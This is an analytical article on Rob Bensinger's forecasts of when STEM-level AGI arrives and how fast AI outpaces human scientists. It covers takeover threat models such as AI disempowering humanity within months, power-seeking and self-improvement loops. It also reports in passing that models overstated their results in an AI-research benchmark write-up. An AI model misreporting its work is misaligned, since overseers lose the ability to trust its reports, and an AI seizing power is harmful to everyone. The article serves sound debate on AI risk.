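# Rob Bensinger on AGI timelines and takeoff speed

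## What Bensinger means by STEM-level AGI

Rob Bensinger is a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. He joined in 2013, and MIRI's staff page *Rob Bensinger* lists him under Communications, where he explains the institute's research and strategy to outsiders. He was still doing this in mid-2026, when *Announcing* (Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger, 2026) gave MIRI's readers the quarter's news and urged them to ask their political representatives to support an international halt to frontier AI development.

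Since 2018 Bensinger has also published his own expectations about when AI will be able to do science as well as people can, and how fast it will surpass them after that. They appear mostly in posts and comments on the forum LessWrong and in Twitter threads. He writes on his LessWrong profile that his posts reflect his own views and not necessarily those of his employer, MIRI, though the two "agree about an awful lot". His forecasts may also differ from those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the senior MIRI figures he often quotes.

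### Why a forecast needs a threshold

A *timeline*, in this debate, is a forecast of when a given level of AI will exist. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A *discontinuity* is a break in a trend. For example, if each year's best system scores five points higher on some test than the last one did, a sudden jump of fifty points would be a discontinuity.

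Most timelines are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many fields rather than one, but people disagree about what would count. According to *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, the term dates from the early 2000s, when it distinguished such AI from "narrow" systems that recognized zip codes or filtered spam. Its vagueness did little harm while every real system fell far short of every definition, but by 2023 that was no longer the case.

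Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, deals with this by defining AGI before he gives any date. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he puts the chance of it at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. AI has already met the lower threshold of conversing on almost any subject, while a threshold that covered every job, including plumbing, would presumably give later dates.

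The estimated speed of takeoff also depends on the threshold, because takeoff is timed from when AI reaches it. Someone who counts GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, as human-level would say takeoff has already lasted more than three and a half years, while someone whose threshold is an AI that can do a physicist's whole job may think it hasn't begun. They could agree about what every system built so far can do and still disagree about whether takeoff is slow.

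### The threshold of April 2023

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) lists ten reasons for thinking that advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe. The first is the power of general intelligence, by which Bensinger means "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc." He chose astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, because none of our ancestors survived or had more children by being good at them. Natural selection shaped the brain for other problems, and it happened to work on these too. In a later post, he notes that birds and nematodes also have brains but cannot invent steam engines or land on the Moon.

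Bensinger wrote "STEM-level AGI" rather than just "AGI" because GPT-4 had come out the month before, and he thought it might already count as AGI on some definitions. He expected such systems to be good at other things besides STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). He emphasized science because he worries about how powerful general intelligence is, and much of what he means by that is that science is powerful. He also thinks that all the sciences together are worth far more than the sum of their separate effects.

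Bensinger uses AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, as an example of a strong reasoner that is not a STEM-level AGI. AlphaGo can consider only sequences of Go board states, while a scientist has to consider sequences of states of the physical universe, which Bensinger thinks involves at least some problems of a different kind. A Go board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, and the rules fix exactly what a move does to them. A patient or a jet engine can't be described that completely. In a footnote, he says that a reasoner dealing with the physical world must model it at many levels of detail, choose the level that suits the question, and devote a large part of its computing power to the few questions that bear on the problem. AlphaGo also has to avoid wasted thought, but it can do so with methods specific to Go, whereas a reasoner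 working across the sciences needs ways of directing its attention that also work on unfamiliar problems. Bensinger leaves open where an AI would get these. Its programmers might build them in, training might produce them, or the AI might develop some of them while refining its own thinking.

He thinks generality is a matter of degree. AlphaZero, which mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, is more general than its predecessor AlphaGo, and even human brains are not perfectly general.

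To make the threshold concrete, Bensinger names two abilities that he expects people to automate only after they have built STEM-level AGI, if they ever do:

- performing open-heart surgery with a high success rate in a messy, ordinary, non-standardized operating environment;
- matching smart humans in one hard science, across all the scientific work that humans do in it.

He suspects that a narrow system could do either job in principle, but he "very strongly" expects engineers to find a general reasoner that can do them before they find a narrow one. He reasons by analogy with evolution, which produced general intelligence long before there was any science for it to do. He presumably thinks one general method is easier to find than a separate solution for each thing that can go wrong in an operating room.

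The analogy seems too weak for that much confidence. Engineers can aim directly at surgery, which natural selection could not. They can record thousands of operations, build simulators and spend years on a single task, and AlphaGo itself came from that kind of effort. Bensinger's case is helped by his specifying an ordinary, messy operating room, because this rules out the engineer's usual shortcut of simplifying the surroundings until a narrow machine can work there. A robot that could perform open-heart surgery in ordinary hospitals, but lacked the underlying abilities needed for chemistry or physics, would refute his forecast.

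### What he added in May 2023

A few weeks later the philosopher David Chalmers asked for a version of the case with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger answered with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023), which defines STEM-level AGI as having "the basic mental machinery" for reasoning about all the hard sciences as well as humans do. A system might have this machinery and still be hopeless at physics because, like many clever people, it had never learned any.

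Bensinger concedes in the footnotes that the term has no formal definition and that "basic mental machinery" is vague. He disagrees with anyone who might argue that GPT-4 already had this machinery, or that it was like John von Neumann as a small child, who could not yet do science but had a brain that would develop the ability. He admits that the line between having the machinery and having something that will predictably develop into it may not be clear. In the comments, he says he bases his view of GPT-4 on a "gestalt impression" of its output rather than a detailed model of general intelligence.

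Bensinger also offers a definition based on performance, for readers who dislike talk of machinery. It defines STEM-level AI as AI that can match smart humans in a specific hard science, across all the work they do in that field. He expects such AI to generalize to the other sciences, and he thinks the risk of extinction begins at this level.

This second definition repeats, almost word for word, one of the two examples from April, but uses it differently. In April, Bensinger expected people to automate the whole work of one science only after reaching the threshold, whereas in May automating that work became the threshold. A system that did everything chemists do but could never learn anything else would have disproved his April prediction that general reasoners would come first. Under the May definition, it would count as STEM-level AI, so that part of his prediction could not fail. The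 surgery example avoids this problem.

In the comments, one reader called "STEM-level" a type error, arguing that STEM is a domain and has no level. Another asked which human the AI has to match. Bensinger replied that he has in mind a productive scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a field that requires understanding the physical world well. The AI would have to apply theories to real phenomena, design technology and experiments, operate equipment, and come up with new ideas that turn out to be true and important. It doesn't have to meet a Nobel Prize standard, and humans may still be better at some things, but it has to be "fully doing science".

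When asked for a percentile, Bensinger was unsure but suggested perhaps the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates, who might themselves be the top 1% of Americans in STEM ability. Together, those figures give the top 0.05%, or one American in 2,000.

The two definitions therefore disagree about most people. Bensinger tends to regard humans in general as STEM-level, since top scientists are not a separate species and complicated mental machinery cannot appear in a few individuals within one generation. Nearly everyone then meets the machinery definition, but 1,999 people in 2,000 fail the performance test. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* makes the general case against such standards. Bensinger can answer that an untrained person and a broken machine fail for different reasons, but then he has to use the vague idea of machinery to explain the results of the performance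 test.

He also argued, in a thought experiment, that a million chimpanzees given billions of years but no selective breeding would probably fail to build a superintelligence, while top human scientists would succeed given enough time. He is mostly happy to call an AI STEM-level if it would eventually succeed too, given time, data and infrastructure. He does not offer this as a strict definition, because a dumb, narrow program might in principle bootstrap its way to superintelligence. Nobody could run the experiment as a test, but it illustrates how wide a gap he saw between GPT-4 and the systems he fears.

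In the May post, Bensinger also uses an unusual date for the "invention" of STEM-level AGI, the moment when a developer correctly recognizes that it could build a working system within a year. "Early" STEM-level AGI is whatever people build in the five years after that. Up to a year of those five may therefore pass before any such system runs, even if the developer starts at once, and outsiders may not know that the five years have begun.

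### The higher bar of STEM+ AI

In December 2023, Bensinger published *AI Views Snapshots*, a grid of statements about AI that people mark with probabilities. It uses a different threshold, "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

An AI running a battery laboratory might read the literature, pick its own questions, design the experiments, operate the furnaces and test rigs, and publish a few original results each year that other groups confirm. A strong university chemist does about as much, so the AI would be STEM-level AGI by Bensinger's performance test. It would not be STEM+ AI if the best living electrochemists still made more important discoveries.

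Any system that counts as STEM+ AI also counts as STEM-level AGI, so in his forecasts the probability of STEM-level AGI by a given year must be at least as high as the probability of STEM+ AI by that year. Bensinger expects the gap between the two to be short. The unevenness of AI abilities gives some support to that. A commenter on *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* recalls a chart in which the first system to equal humans on every axis is already well above them on most. The battery chemist would presumably calculate faster and remember more than any rival from the start, and only its weak points would keep it from counting as STEM+ AI.

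### Measuring it

Google DeepMind researchers led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a six-level scale for AI in 2023, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts. The scale runs from "No AI" to "Superhuman", rates narrow and general systems separately, and is based on what a system demonstrably does. The researchers set out to avoid criteria like Bensinger's formula about mental machinery. His performance test is closer to theirs, but testing a system on "all the scientific work" in a field would take a very long time.

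Some parts of STEM ability are easy to test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes ChemBench, a collection of more than 2,700 chemistry questions on which the best models beat the average of human experts, but it also reports that frontier models still could not reproduce published research. An AI can therefore look superhuman or inadequate depending on which part of a chemist's job is tested. Song and colleagues tried to measure discovery itself, with a benchmark that is closer to research than an exam is. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only slightly higher than the company's older o3 and did worse in eight scenarios. Both models are out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about AI in late 2026.

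The choice of problem is harder to grade. At a physicists' discussion covered by Physics World, four experts roughly agreed that people contribute taste, or the knack of asking good questions, and two of them thought that AI might acquire it within a decade. A test of taste partly measures agreement with physicists if a good question is one they find interesting, and it may take years to grade if a good question is one that leads to useful research.

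A system that proves theorems better than any mathematician but is poor at open-ended research falls well short of the performance test. Bensinger asks for a science that requires understanding the physical world, including the ability to run experiments and use physical tools. Proving a stated theorem is also rather like playing Go, because the rules determine which steps are legal and a checker can verify that the proof is complete.

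It is unclear whether the prover meets the machinery definition. It may lack some machinery that every scientist has, or it may have all the machinery it needs and have never done research. One could try to find out by giving it the literature, the equipment and a few years of practice, and seeing whether it improves as a student would. If it did, Bensinger's definition would imply that it had been STEM-level AGI, or close to it, before anyone could tell.

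## When he expects it to arrive

Bensinger gave his plainest forecast in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023). He wrote that STEM-level AGI was probably not 50 or 150 years away and "could well be 5 years or 15", which would mean 2028 or 2038.

He gave no probabilities, and "could well be" might mean 20% or 60%. He also left out the years between 2038 and 2073. Each long figure is ten times a short one, so he was presumably contrasting years with generations rather than picking out two dates. This makes the forecast hard to score. It could still be right if 2028 passes without STEM-level AGI, and an arrival in 2045 would fit it poorly without contradicting it. Scott Alexander takes a much bigger risk of being wrong because he names a year for each of three probabilities.

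Bensinger used the same figures in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long series of essays arguing that superintelligence was close. In *Response to Aschenbrenner's “Situational Awareness”*, Bensinger found many flaws in the arguments for this but agreed that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years off rather than 50 or more. That meant 2029 or 2039. He was now counting from a later date and forecasting AI far beyond human ability rather than STEM-level AGI, though someone who expects AI to overtake human scientists quickly would expect both at nearly the same time. He also warned that superintelligence might take much less computing power to train than Aschenbrenner's plan assumed, in which case it could come sooner.

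By 2026, the later of Bensinger's two original years no longer looked early. The philosopher Toby Ord told Rob Wiblin in an interview that he thought transformative AI was as likely to arrive before 2038 as after. He was referring to AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress. He gave several reasons why it might still be more than a decade away, but he couldn't rule out that it would arrive within nine months.

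### The barriers that fell

Bensinger says he won't argue for his dates beyond pointing to the field's recent progress and quoting remarks Nate Soares made in early 2021. The remarks appear to come from Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a review of a report by Joe Carlsmith of the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith had put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5% or more, and Soares thought that was much too low.

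Soares recalls that around 2006 people thought AGI was far off because computers couldn't handle basic image recognition, Go, the strategy game StarCraft, simple programming, or Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. By 2021 computers could do nearly all of these, and in his view nobody had equally definite examples to replace them.

Soares considers two candidates, programming and theorem proving. Computers could already do both badly. He grants that they couldn't yet do either well, but he thinks a machine that could would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI already", so waiting for it would give almost no warning. He attributes the rest of the gap to "intangibles", which nobody can watch for.

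In 2021, Soares concluded that he was in the "penultimate epistemic state" about timelines. In the final state, he would know of a project on the brink of success. He knew of none, but he wouldn't have been very shocked to hear of one. He thought the news might come in 2 years, or 10, or 20. Whenever it came, he couldn't complain that other things should have happened first, because they already had.

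This argument works better against confident long timelines than in favor of short ones. The old barriers fell partly because people had wrongly guessed that tasks such as Go need general intelligence. That history of bad tests is a reason to distrust anyone who says AGI must be far away, but it can't show that AGI is near, because without a good test nobody can tell whether it is near or far. Soares's range of 2 to 20 years allows for a lot of this ignorance. Bensinger's "probably not 50" is a stronger claim, and it has to rest on the recent progress he mentions. There was plenty of progress to point to a month after GPT-4's release, but he doesn't explain how to derive a date from it.

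### Good theorem proving, without AGI so far

Soares's remark about theorem proving can now be checked. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis in every dimension. A version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, followed a day after the discovery. It would be hard to call this the "bad" version of theorem proving.

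AI has also become much better at programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have an even chance of completing software engineering jobs that would take a person years or decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work didn't need many new ideas.

Research has proved harder. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. It reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that, after experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are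 weaker evidence of an ability to invent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions on which human researchers had not yet published their own work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

So AI is now excellent at proving theorems but still does poorly at some kinds of research that Bensinger counts as part of doing science. The models that failed Epoch's test may be weaker than the ones that found the proof, so the comparison is a little inexact. Soares could also say that a hair's breadth might take a year to cross, and the proof was less than two months old in early December 2026. His remark will look very good if STEM-level AGI appears in 2027, and wrong if it takes until 2035. He couldn't fairly reply then that the theorem proving wasn't good enough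 after all, because that would define "good" as whatever AGI turns out to have.

An estimate from Redwood Research of the probability that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to a bit below 30%. That is a large move toward Soares's view, but it still leaves a chance of more than 70% that AI will be writing enormous programs for at least two more years before it can do all of the research at an AI company.

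Epoch's test also weakens the claim that only intangibles remain. It scores models on a definite task, inventing a training method that matches a recent human one, and the models scored low. AI may master this task too, perhaps soon, as it did Go and image recognition, but until then forecasters have something to watch that Soares thought was missing in 2021.

### How much depends on the year

Bensinger thinks it is very difficult to predict when a technology will arrive, and plausibly close to impossible unless it is imminent. Reasonable people can therefore disagree a lot about when AGI will arrive, and he doesn't think they need to agree. If AGI were 50 years away, he would still call it the largest single risk humanity faces. He thinks alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, could easily take longer than that, even if people did only the minimum alignment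 work needed to survive.

He also thinks it is bad to debate the question in public. To argue about when STEM-level AGI will come, people have to say how they expect someone to build it, and a better understanding of the possible routes could help someone build it sooner. This is a coherent reason for silence, but it means a reader can't check the part of his forecast that depends on a view about routes, or tell whether he is withholding a detailed view or has only a general impression.

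Yet he calls timelines "a major reason" for his pessimism, and he says that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away. This is consistent with his not caring much about agreement on dates, because he is pessimistic at nearly all the dates that people in the field argue about. He expects disaster if AGI is 5 years away, and he thinks there may not be enough time even if it is 50 years away. His outlook changes somewhere between 50 and 200 years. Moving his forecast from 2028 to 2038 would mean ten more years for alignment researchers, which he would presumably welcome, but it would not change his conclusion.

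By contrast, someone who thinks alignment needs about ten years of work would expect failure if AGI arrives in 2028, but a fair chance of success if it arrives in 2038. Much of the disagreement over whether timelines matter is therefore about how hard alignment is.

### The grid of December 2023

On 13 December, eight months after the April post, Bensinger published *AI Views Snapshots* (Bensinger, 2023) on LessWrong, having first posted it on Twitter. It contains a grid of statements for people to assign probabilities to. They can also mark which probabilities they think a "reasonable and informed" person could hold. Bensinger complained that arguments about AI risk on Twitter had become about which tribe a person belonged to, such as "doomer" or "accelerationist", and he wanted more concrete claims and probabilities and fewer slogans. One reader interpreted "reasonable and informed" strictly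 and doubted that even a thousand people on earth qualified.

Two of the statements are about dates, and both use his higher bar of STEM+ AI, which has to beat the best human scientists:

- "STEM+ AI will exist by the year 2035."
- "STEM+ AI will exist by the year 2100."

Three more ask what happens afterward. Two of them suppose that someone has built STEM+ AI:

- "within 10 years AIs will be (individually or collectively) able to disempower humanity";
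- "within 10 years AIs will disempower humanity".

The last is about the first STEM+ AI, if there ever is one, and states that this system will take power away from humanity in three months or less.

Bensinger published his answers as an image and suggested that people fill in their own before looking, so that his numbers wouldn't anchor them. Commenters on the post describe only one of his answers, and it isn't about timing. One reader was worried to see someone from MIRI, which had long focused on technical research, give odds of about 90% that such research is less useful than policy work for preventing AI catastrophes.

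The 2035 statement is the most useful one for pinning down a timeline, because 2035 falls between the 5 and 15 years of the April post and the statement takes a number as its answer. But Bensinger's wording doesn't specify which year's scientists AI is compared with, so the standard can change over time. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister of digital affairs, answered that STEM+ AI will exist by 2035 but not by 2100. When another reader asked whether this was a contradiction, Tang explained that human scientists would improve a great deal, with AI helping them to work together, so machines would no longer be better than the best of them. Few people would share Tang's expectation, but Tang's reading of the definition is fair.

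A different commenter objected to the three-month statement because it asks two questions at once. One is whether AI gains power that fast, and the other is whether it then uses that power against people. The probability is a product:

P(disempowers humanity in 3 months) = P(able to in 3 months) × P(does so if able)

Suppose two hypothetical forecasters, Anna and Ben, both write 9% in the grid. Anna thinks AI has a 90% chance of becoming able to disempower humanity within three months, but only a 10% chance of doing so if it can. Ben puts the first chance at 10% and the second at 90%. Anna expects a very fast takeoff and well-behaved AI, while Ben expects a slower takeoff and AI that disempowers humanity if it can.

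A high answer is more informative than a low one, which could come from optimism about either factor. Anyone who writes 60% must think AI has at least a 60% chance of becoming that powerful within three months, because it would need that power to act.

The ten-year statements partly fix this because they cover ability and action separately. Someone who answers 80% for "able to" and 40% for "will" (again, invented numbers) thinks AI that is able to act will do so about half the time. That proportion doesn't apply neatly to the three-month statement, which is about the first STEM+ system alone, while the ten-year statements count all AIs together. An AI that could act in the second month might also wait.

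The people who filled in the grid disagreed about both factors. One said the probability of the three-month statement was almost certainly below 1%, partly because he thinks alignment is very easy and partly because he thinks society can't change that fast, so a takeover would need at least a decade. He also gave less than 1% to AI disempowering humanity within ten years. Another argued that STEM+ systems will in practice either already seek power or quickly lead to systems that do. If that is right, the second factor is high, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about speed.

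The word "disempower" was also open to interpretation. One respondent decided that humanity remains in power as long as most governments collect taxes and spend them on things like roads and hospitals, and at least half of the world's energy goes toward ends that specific people want. He doubted that humanity had ever been in power under a stricter reading, which requires people to use their power mainly to help humanity flourish over the long term.

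### A survey that used his definition

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academic researchers. He defined AGI for them using the wording of the STEM+ bar, which he credited to Bensinger's April 2023 post rather than to the December grid. He drew the survey's nine statements from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts, not from Bensinger's grid. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from the interviews.

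Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Those who thought existing paradigms could produce AGI were less likely to think it was too far off to worry about. The small group of safety researchers gave an average score of 3.57 on whether existing paradigms are enough (1 is strong disagreement and 5 is strong agreement), compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry.

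These figures suggest that most of the experts had longer timelines than Bensinger, but the evidence is weak. About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, all before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026. Field asked when they wanted someone to build AGI, not when they expected it. Because the definition of AGI is so demanding, some who thought AGI was far away might have given an earlier date for AI that only matched a good scientist.

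The statement about distance also shares a fault with Bensinger's three-month statement. It combines a date with a judgment about what is worth worrying about, so someone who expected AGI in 2060 could agree or disagree with it. Bensinger would disagree even if he thought AGI was 50 years away.

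## Why he expects AI to pass human scientists quickly

Bensinger expects AI to become far better than people at science soon after it first matches them. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he writes that STEM-level AGI is likely to "vastly outperform human intelligence immediately (or very quickly)".

Bensinger's "very quickly" can mean a few years. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected in the comments that AI might take that long to pass through the human range, rather than doing so immediately. Bensinger replied that he would call four years "very soon", and that his thesis is more like "we won't have decades". He thought it extremely likely that the transition would take at most a few years. He added that having two and a half years with STEM-level AGI before any system could destroy the world would barely change his estimate of the danger, while six years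 would start to give him more hope.

### His reasons

In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger says MIRI has never written a canonical list of its reasons for expecting STEM-level AGI to be very powerful. His April post gives a short list of his own. In most of the items, he infers something about AI scientists from an observation about people or computers.

He observes that humans are not near a cognitive ceiling. Chess is a good example. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by a group that studies the history and future of AI progress, gives the highest human rating ever as 2882 and the best program's rating in July 2020 as 3558. If the two ratings are comparable, the standard formula gives the human an expected score of

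1 / (1 + 10^(676/400)) ≈ 0.02

or two points in a hundred games. Bensinger infers that science has similar room above the best humans, and thinks it would be weird if it were an exception. He is probably right, but this doesn't tell us how long AI will take to use the room.

Human reasoning is also full of biases and blind spots. Bensinger points out that scientists and mathematicians have often taken decades to make technically simple advances. An AI may share these faults. One commenter argued that language models acquire human biases and limitations because they learn from human writing. Even so, an AI with somewhat different blind spots could find some of the simple advances that people have missed.

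People have tiny working memories and can barely multiply smallish numbers in their heads. Bensinger imagines a reasoner that holds thousands of mathematical structures in mind at once, and he suggests that some discoveries might occur only to a reasoner like that. This suggestion is a conjecture, unlike the human limits, which are observed. The fair comparison is between an AI and a scientist with a computer, since scientists already use computers to make up for their bad arithmetic. But a computer doesn't let them hold thousands of structures in mind at once, so his point about memory is stronger than his point about arithmetic.

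Natural selection did not shape the brain for science, beyond simple abilities such as telling four objects from five. Engineers can deliberately optimize an AI for mathematics or engineering, using many tools that evolution lacked. Bensinger infers that they will produce better scientists than evolution did by accident. He notes that people often cite these tools as a reason to hope engineers can align AI, and he thinks they are also a reason to expect more capable AI.

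Software, unlike human intelligence, improves with more computing power, and the speed of takeoff depends partly on how much it improves. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Katja Grace (2015) estimated that chess programs gain only 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubles. From the correlation between brain size and intelligence, she very roughly estimated that humans would gain about 300 points if their brains doubled in size. The human range in chess covers about 2,100 points, starting from a beginner's rating of about 800. A program that gains 60 points per doubling needs 35 doublings to cross that range, or 34 billion times as much hardware. At 300 points per doubling, it needs seven doublings, or 128 times as much. An AI that scaled like a brain might cross the range very quickly, but Grace considered it an open question whether any AI would.

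Finally, Bensinger observes that developers use far more computing power to train an AI than to run it, and he expects this to remain true for AGI. He doesn't say why this matters, but presumably it's because a developer could use the training hardware to run many copies. If one copy of an AI scientist needed a ten-thousandth of the cluster it was trained on, the developer could have 10,000 at work on the day training ends. He adds that the world probably already has more than enough computing power for AGI, if anyone knew how to train it at all efficiently.

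Another commenter objected that almost all of these reasons concern how intelligent AI can get rather than how fast it will get there. Physics allows buildings far taller than any we have, but that doesn't mean heights will suddenly jump from 500 meters to 50,000. I think the objection holds for the points about ceilings, biases, memory and evolution, but less well for those about computing power, because adding hardware and starting more copies are ways to improve quickly. Bayesian Investor, a blog critical of MIRI, makes a similar distinction: it accepts that there is no ceiling at human level but disputes the "slippery slope" from there to superintelligence.

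### Many routes to the same result

Bensinger also thinks any one of several advantages would be enough for an AI scientist to pull ahead of human scientists. It might think faster, be better at mathematics, use more hardware, or be good at improving hardware. For AI to stay near human level long enough for society to adapt, it would have to lack all of these advantages.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose there are four routes to a fast overtaking, each with a 40% chance of working, and that the routes are independent. The chance that at least one works is

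1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%

Someone who doubts each route individually should then still expect AI to pass human scientists quickly. But this depends heavily on the routes being independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared obstacle blocks all four routes, and that each route has a 57% chance without it. Each route still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 68%. If the routes always succeed or fail together, that chance is only 40%.

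The real routes probably do share obstacles. A fast thinker and a brilliant mathematician both have to wait for the same slow experiment.

Bensinger warns against relying too much on arguments of this kind, although he is discussing AI catastrophe in general rather than takeoff speed. He doesn't consider the number of paths to disaster conclusive, because NASA usually launches rockets successfully even though many things have to go right at once. People can hit a narrow target when they work at it. AI is unlikely to stay near human level by chance, but governments could try to keep it there by stopping companies from training anything stronger.

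### How long AI took to pass humans at other tasks

To illustrate what he expects, Bensinger quotes 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The passage describes how Go programs went in one year from being unable to win a match against the worst professionals to being unbeatable by the best. He calls the example "non-representative", and the longer record supports that description.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, but finds that programs had probably passed human beginners by 1987. The famous year came at the end of a climb of more than 30 years. AI Impacts (2020) has collected times for several other tasks, including English draughts and StarCraft:

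| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

Most of these figures, which seem to count against Bensinger, measure progress from beginner level. His threshold is a productive scientist, perhaps one American in 2,000, so the range from professional to champion is a better comparison. In Go, AI crossed that range faster than the levels below it, and it kept improving quickly afterward. By October 2017, a new version of AlphaGo could win 89 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the top player in May. On a chess-style rating scale, that is a gain of about 360 points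 in five months.

Progress in chess was slower, with programs going from a rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year. Professional level is about 2200, so at that pace programs would have taken about 16 years to get from there to beating the highest human rating. Bensinger expects AI to spend much less than 16 years at the level of professional scientists.

### Faster crossings in 2025 and 2026

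Some recent results are much faster than most of those in the table. Bensinger couldn't have used them as evidence in 2023, but they are relevant to his claim.

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version 14 months later.

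The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In forecasting, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. By spring 2026 their lead had almost disappeared, and on questions from May to August 2026 it was 0.26 points, a statistical tie.

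These results show that AI can go from poor to very good at difficult work in little more than a year. They are weaker evidence for Bensinger's claim, which is about what happens next. A model can't score above 100% on FrontierMath, so the test can't measure how far AI surpasses the people who wrote it. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent still fell short of the human's work on most projects.

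Forecasting is the most direct test of the three, because it compares AI with experts both before and after AI catches up. The bots caught up with the professionals very quickly but did not pull far ahead of them in the next few months. That is a short time, and there may be little room to improve on professional forecasts, since some events, such as coin tosses, can't be predicted. Still, the result is mild evidence against the view that AI will pass experts "immediately" in the strict sense.

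### What MIRI says in "The Problem"

Bensinger returned to the subject in *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger of AI that MIRI published on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. According to a footnote, he was its main writer, with major contributions from Mitchell Howe. Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it. It presents MIRI's view, so it is a weaker guide to his personal opinions than the 2023 posts.

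MIRI gives many of the same reasons. It adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that connecting ten times as many chips is easier than widening the human birth canal, which limits the size of our brains. It also emphasizes self-improvement more. An AI that improves its own design may become better at making further improvements, which could produce a feedback loop. MIRI concludes that AI is much less likely to get stuck for long at the level of the best human scientists.

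MIRI later makes the much stronger claim that AI vastly outperforms any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". Greenblatt replied "Citation needed?" and listed Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming as counterexamples. He asked whether "very soon" meant "typically within 10 years, often within just a few years".

A defender of the text agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". This person estimated that AI took about 8 years in Go, and about 40 in chess, to progress from passable play to vastly outstripping humans. But the defender also argued that AI can take over a job suddenly if the job is narrow enough. Suppose a company needs to label photographs with an error rate below 10%. A program with a 15% error rate is useless to it, but one with a 9% error rate can replace its human labelers at once, because the program is also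 faster and cheaper and never gets tired.

I think this explains well why automation can feel sudden, but it doesn't support the original sentence. The program in the example is faster and cheaper than a careful person, but still less accurate. Speed and cost would matter a great deal for AI scientists too, but an AI could have both advantages and still be a mediocre scientist, rather than one with better ideas than any human.

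Another critic said the exaggeration matters because several years of roughly human-level AI would give people time to see that it is a huge deal, study how it goes wrong, and use it to work on alignment. The critic thought a three-year window made an AI takeover about three times less likely. Bensinger had said in 2023 that two and a half years would make little difference to him, so the two could agree completely about takeoff speed and still disagree about the danger. MIRI's website still has the disputed sentence.

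### Experiments take time

Perhaps the best objection to the idea that AI will quickly pass human scientists is that scientists have to do more than think. One commenter on Bensinger's April post wrote that no amount of intelligence will shorten a centrifuge run that takes at least an hour. Another listed money, energy, robots, raw materials and regulation among the things that would slow an AI down.

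Suppose a research project consists of 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments. If an AI thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, the project speeds up by

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,000) ≈ 10 times

Almost all the remaining time is waiting. If half the original project was waiting, it would only go twice as fast.

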